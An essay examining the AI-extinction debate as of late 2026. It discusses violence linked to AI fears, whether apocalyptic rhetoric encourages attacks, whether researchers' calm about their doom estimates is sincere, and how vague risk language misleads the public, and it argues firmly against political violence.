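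The Zizians, an older and stranger case, were a small, cult-like group around Ziz LaSota, who had been on the radical edge of the rationalist community. Abrams reports that the group is linked to six deaths. She says LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and to accept violence as a way to stop it. That motive does not fit the victims well, since the dead include a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Abrams also says that LaSota does not represent rationalists as a whole.

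Neither case has any bearing on how dangerous AI is. In 1856 the abolitionist John Brown and his followers dragged five pro-slavery settlers from their homes in Kansas and killed them, but the killings did not make slavery any less wrong.

Violence can be evidence about a movement's culture, particularly through how other members respond to it. When Virginia hanged Brown in 1859 for a later raid, some of the most admired writers in New England compared him to Christ, which shows that part of his movement had come to accept killing. People in AI safety overwhelmingly denounced the attack on Altman's home. The same month, Mowshowitz called political violence "Completely and Always Unacceptable" in a heading in his newsletter *AI #163*. Yudkowsky said that "only law can prevent extinction", though he also put some of the blame on those who want AI to go as fast as possible, while Marc Andreessen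 blamed the movement's preachers.

Somebody who wants a worldwide halt has a practical reason to reject violence as well as a moral one. Killing an executive would not stop his company, its rivals or other countries, and it would make an agreement among them harder to reach. These denunciations can therefore be sincere, although a critic might argue that anyone who really thought a man was about to kill everyone would be entitled to stop him by force.

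The practical reason against violence, that it would not work, would not be enough alone. People used to weighing enormous stakes may one day calculate that it would work, so a community that teaches this kind of calculation needs a rule against violence that does not depend on the result. Mowshowitz's heading states such a rule.

### Whether talk of apocalypse leads to violence

Abrams argues that apocalyptic language makes attacks more likely. When people believe the end is near, she writes, they tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts, because ordinary ethical rules no longer seem to apply. She finds this pattern in the Islamic State and among white supremacists who try to hasten society's collapse. Ted Kaczynski also justified nearly twenty years of bombings as necessary to save humanity from technology.

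The mechanism is plausible, and Moreno-Gama's statements fit it. But Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of those roughly 100 million adults commit firebombings. Belief in a coming apocalypse must therefore be a very poor predictor of violence unless something else accompanies it, such as mental illness, isolation, or an identifiable enemy who could be stopped.

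AI warnings do give people an enemy. Someone who thinks AI will kill his family can look up the names of the people building it, while a believer in the Rapture has nobody to attack. This makes the comparison with other end-times beliefs less reassuring than the poll suggests. A warning that reaches a hundred million people, as Coxon's did, can get someone killed even if it pushes only one of them to violence.

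Abrams thinks companies must be open about the risks and should describe them soberly. She complains mainly about the language of executives, including Altman. Her advice is easy to follow for anyone with a moderate estimate of the danger, but harder for Yudkowsky, whose considered opinion is that everyone will die. He could soften that opinion only by misreporting it, though he can still add, each time he states it, that violence would not help.

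### What a sincere ten per cent would look like

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses the AI companies of building what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction, and guesses from their conduct that they see themselves as prophets of a new Messianic age. Wennerberg is troubled by how calm the researchers are. He writes that he would be out of his mind if he believed there was a 10–50% chance of extinction next year. He finds the activists of Stop AI more believable, because some of them chained themselves to OpenAI's gates and lived in homeless shelters to keep up their protest.

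Conduct is evidence for a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to behave that way than people who don't. A critic cannot take researchers' alarm as a sign of fanaticism and also take their calm as a sign of insincerity, because he would then think poorly of them whether they were alarmed or calm, and he would learn nothing from their conduct. Newport and Wennerberg each make only one of these inferences, but readers who accept both have this problem.

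People live with risks of 10% or 20% all the time. About one in seven American men aged 60 will die before they are 70. They know roughly what their risk is, and they have check-ups, make wills and book holidays. For a one-year risk like Shlegeris's, a closer comparison is heart failure, which kills about one in five British patients within a year of diagnosis. Some are terrified, but most take their tablets and keep working if they can. When a cardiologist explains these figures calmly, nobody concludes that she doesn't believe them.

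Bomber crews in the Second World War faced a harsher risk, and they still drank, played cards and got engaged between raids. About 125,000 men flew with RAF Bomber Command, and more than 55,000 of them died. If 4% of crews failed to return from each raid, a crew had only a 29% chance of completing a tour of thirty.

A person with a 20% credence in catastrophe should also keep planning for the other 80%. The risk cuts the value of her pension by about a fifth, so she should keep paying into it, though perhaps a little less, whereas someone 95% sure of dying by 2030 should be spending theirs. In the November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, Mowshowitz was thankful for his family, a real vacation, and the fact that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". Someone who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is possible but not likely can consistently write that, but it would be odd coming from someone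 that sure of dying soon.

At 20%, some of her behaviour should still be unusual. She might change careers, give money, warn people publicly or ask the government for rules. Many people in the community have done at least one of these.

Wennerberg suspects another motive, that apocalypse is "a little bit *fun*". The AI Futures Project's preferred future ends with a champagne countdown to superintelligence in 2040, and he observes that the project gives only a few short paragraphs to a future in which nobody builds superintelligence. He says its forecasters reject that future as unrealistic, but that it is also the dullest. He can't know what the forecasters enjoy, but readers can see the difference in the writing. It matters because people tend to find a vivid story more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes a story less probable.

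None of these comparisons fully answers Newport. Neither patients nor cardiologists cause the heart failure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe; people would expect him to ground the planes.

Newport overstates his case when he says the Anthropic employees declared no interest in stopping, because they don't say that in either message he quotes. They usually defend their work by arguing that others would build superintelligence anyway, and less carefully. Suppose the risk would be 20% without Anthropic. If Anthropic joins the race, there is an even chance that it wins and its care reduces the risk to 14%, and an even chance that a rival wins after the extra competition has raised the risk to 24%. The average is 19%,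 so Anthropic has made the world slightly safer. But if the extra competition raises the risk to 28%, the average is 21%, and Anthropic has made the world less safe.

A sincere person could therefore work there. But her justification depends on a number nobody has measured, and her salary and shares give her a financial incentive to believe a value that supports her choice.

### Vague words and other people's lives

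Some of the community's habits deserve criticism whatever the true probability is. One is describing the danger so loosely that readers cannot tell which outcome is meant. After METR's report, Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In a discussion that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee who writes as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others use them to mean a gradual loss of influence.

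People also sometimes drop the conditions attached to a probability. Christiano's 50% applies if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way, and he said he hoped the real probability was much lower. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for 80,000 Hours, first gave the figure with a similar condition, but by the end of the same sentence he was speaking of driving "this risk down from 50%", as if the world already faced that risk.

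The numbers can also make forecasters seem to know more than they do. Christiano told his audience that he had no quantitative model and no set of similar cases, and that any figure was somebody's subjective opinion. Axios reports that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as the kind of estimate a safety engineer would give. Researchers who mean "I don't know, and it could be very bad" would mislead fewer people if they said that first.

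The alarm of November 2026 also spread quickly, even though outsiders mostly could not see the evidence behind it. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published richer data on its own progress. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase on a measure similar to the one on which Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. That does not refute METR, which studied a different company. But forecasters who moved their dates sharply earlier because of Anthropic's figures should say how far they moved them back after seeing OpenAI's.

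According to International Business Times, Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic talked of "crunch time", when their company and its competitors would "decide the fate of humanity". People who talk this way may be sincere, and even correct, but they treat a handful of companies as entitled to make that decision for everyone else. Coxon called the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and someone who thinks the danger is closer to 1% than to 20% can agree with him.
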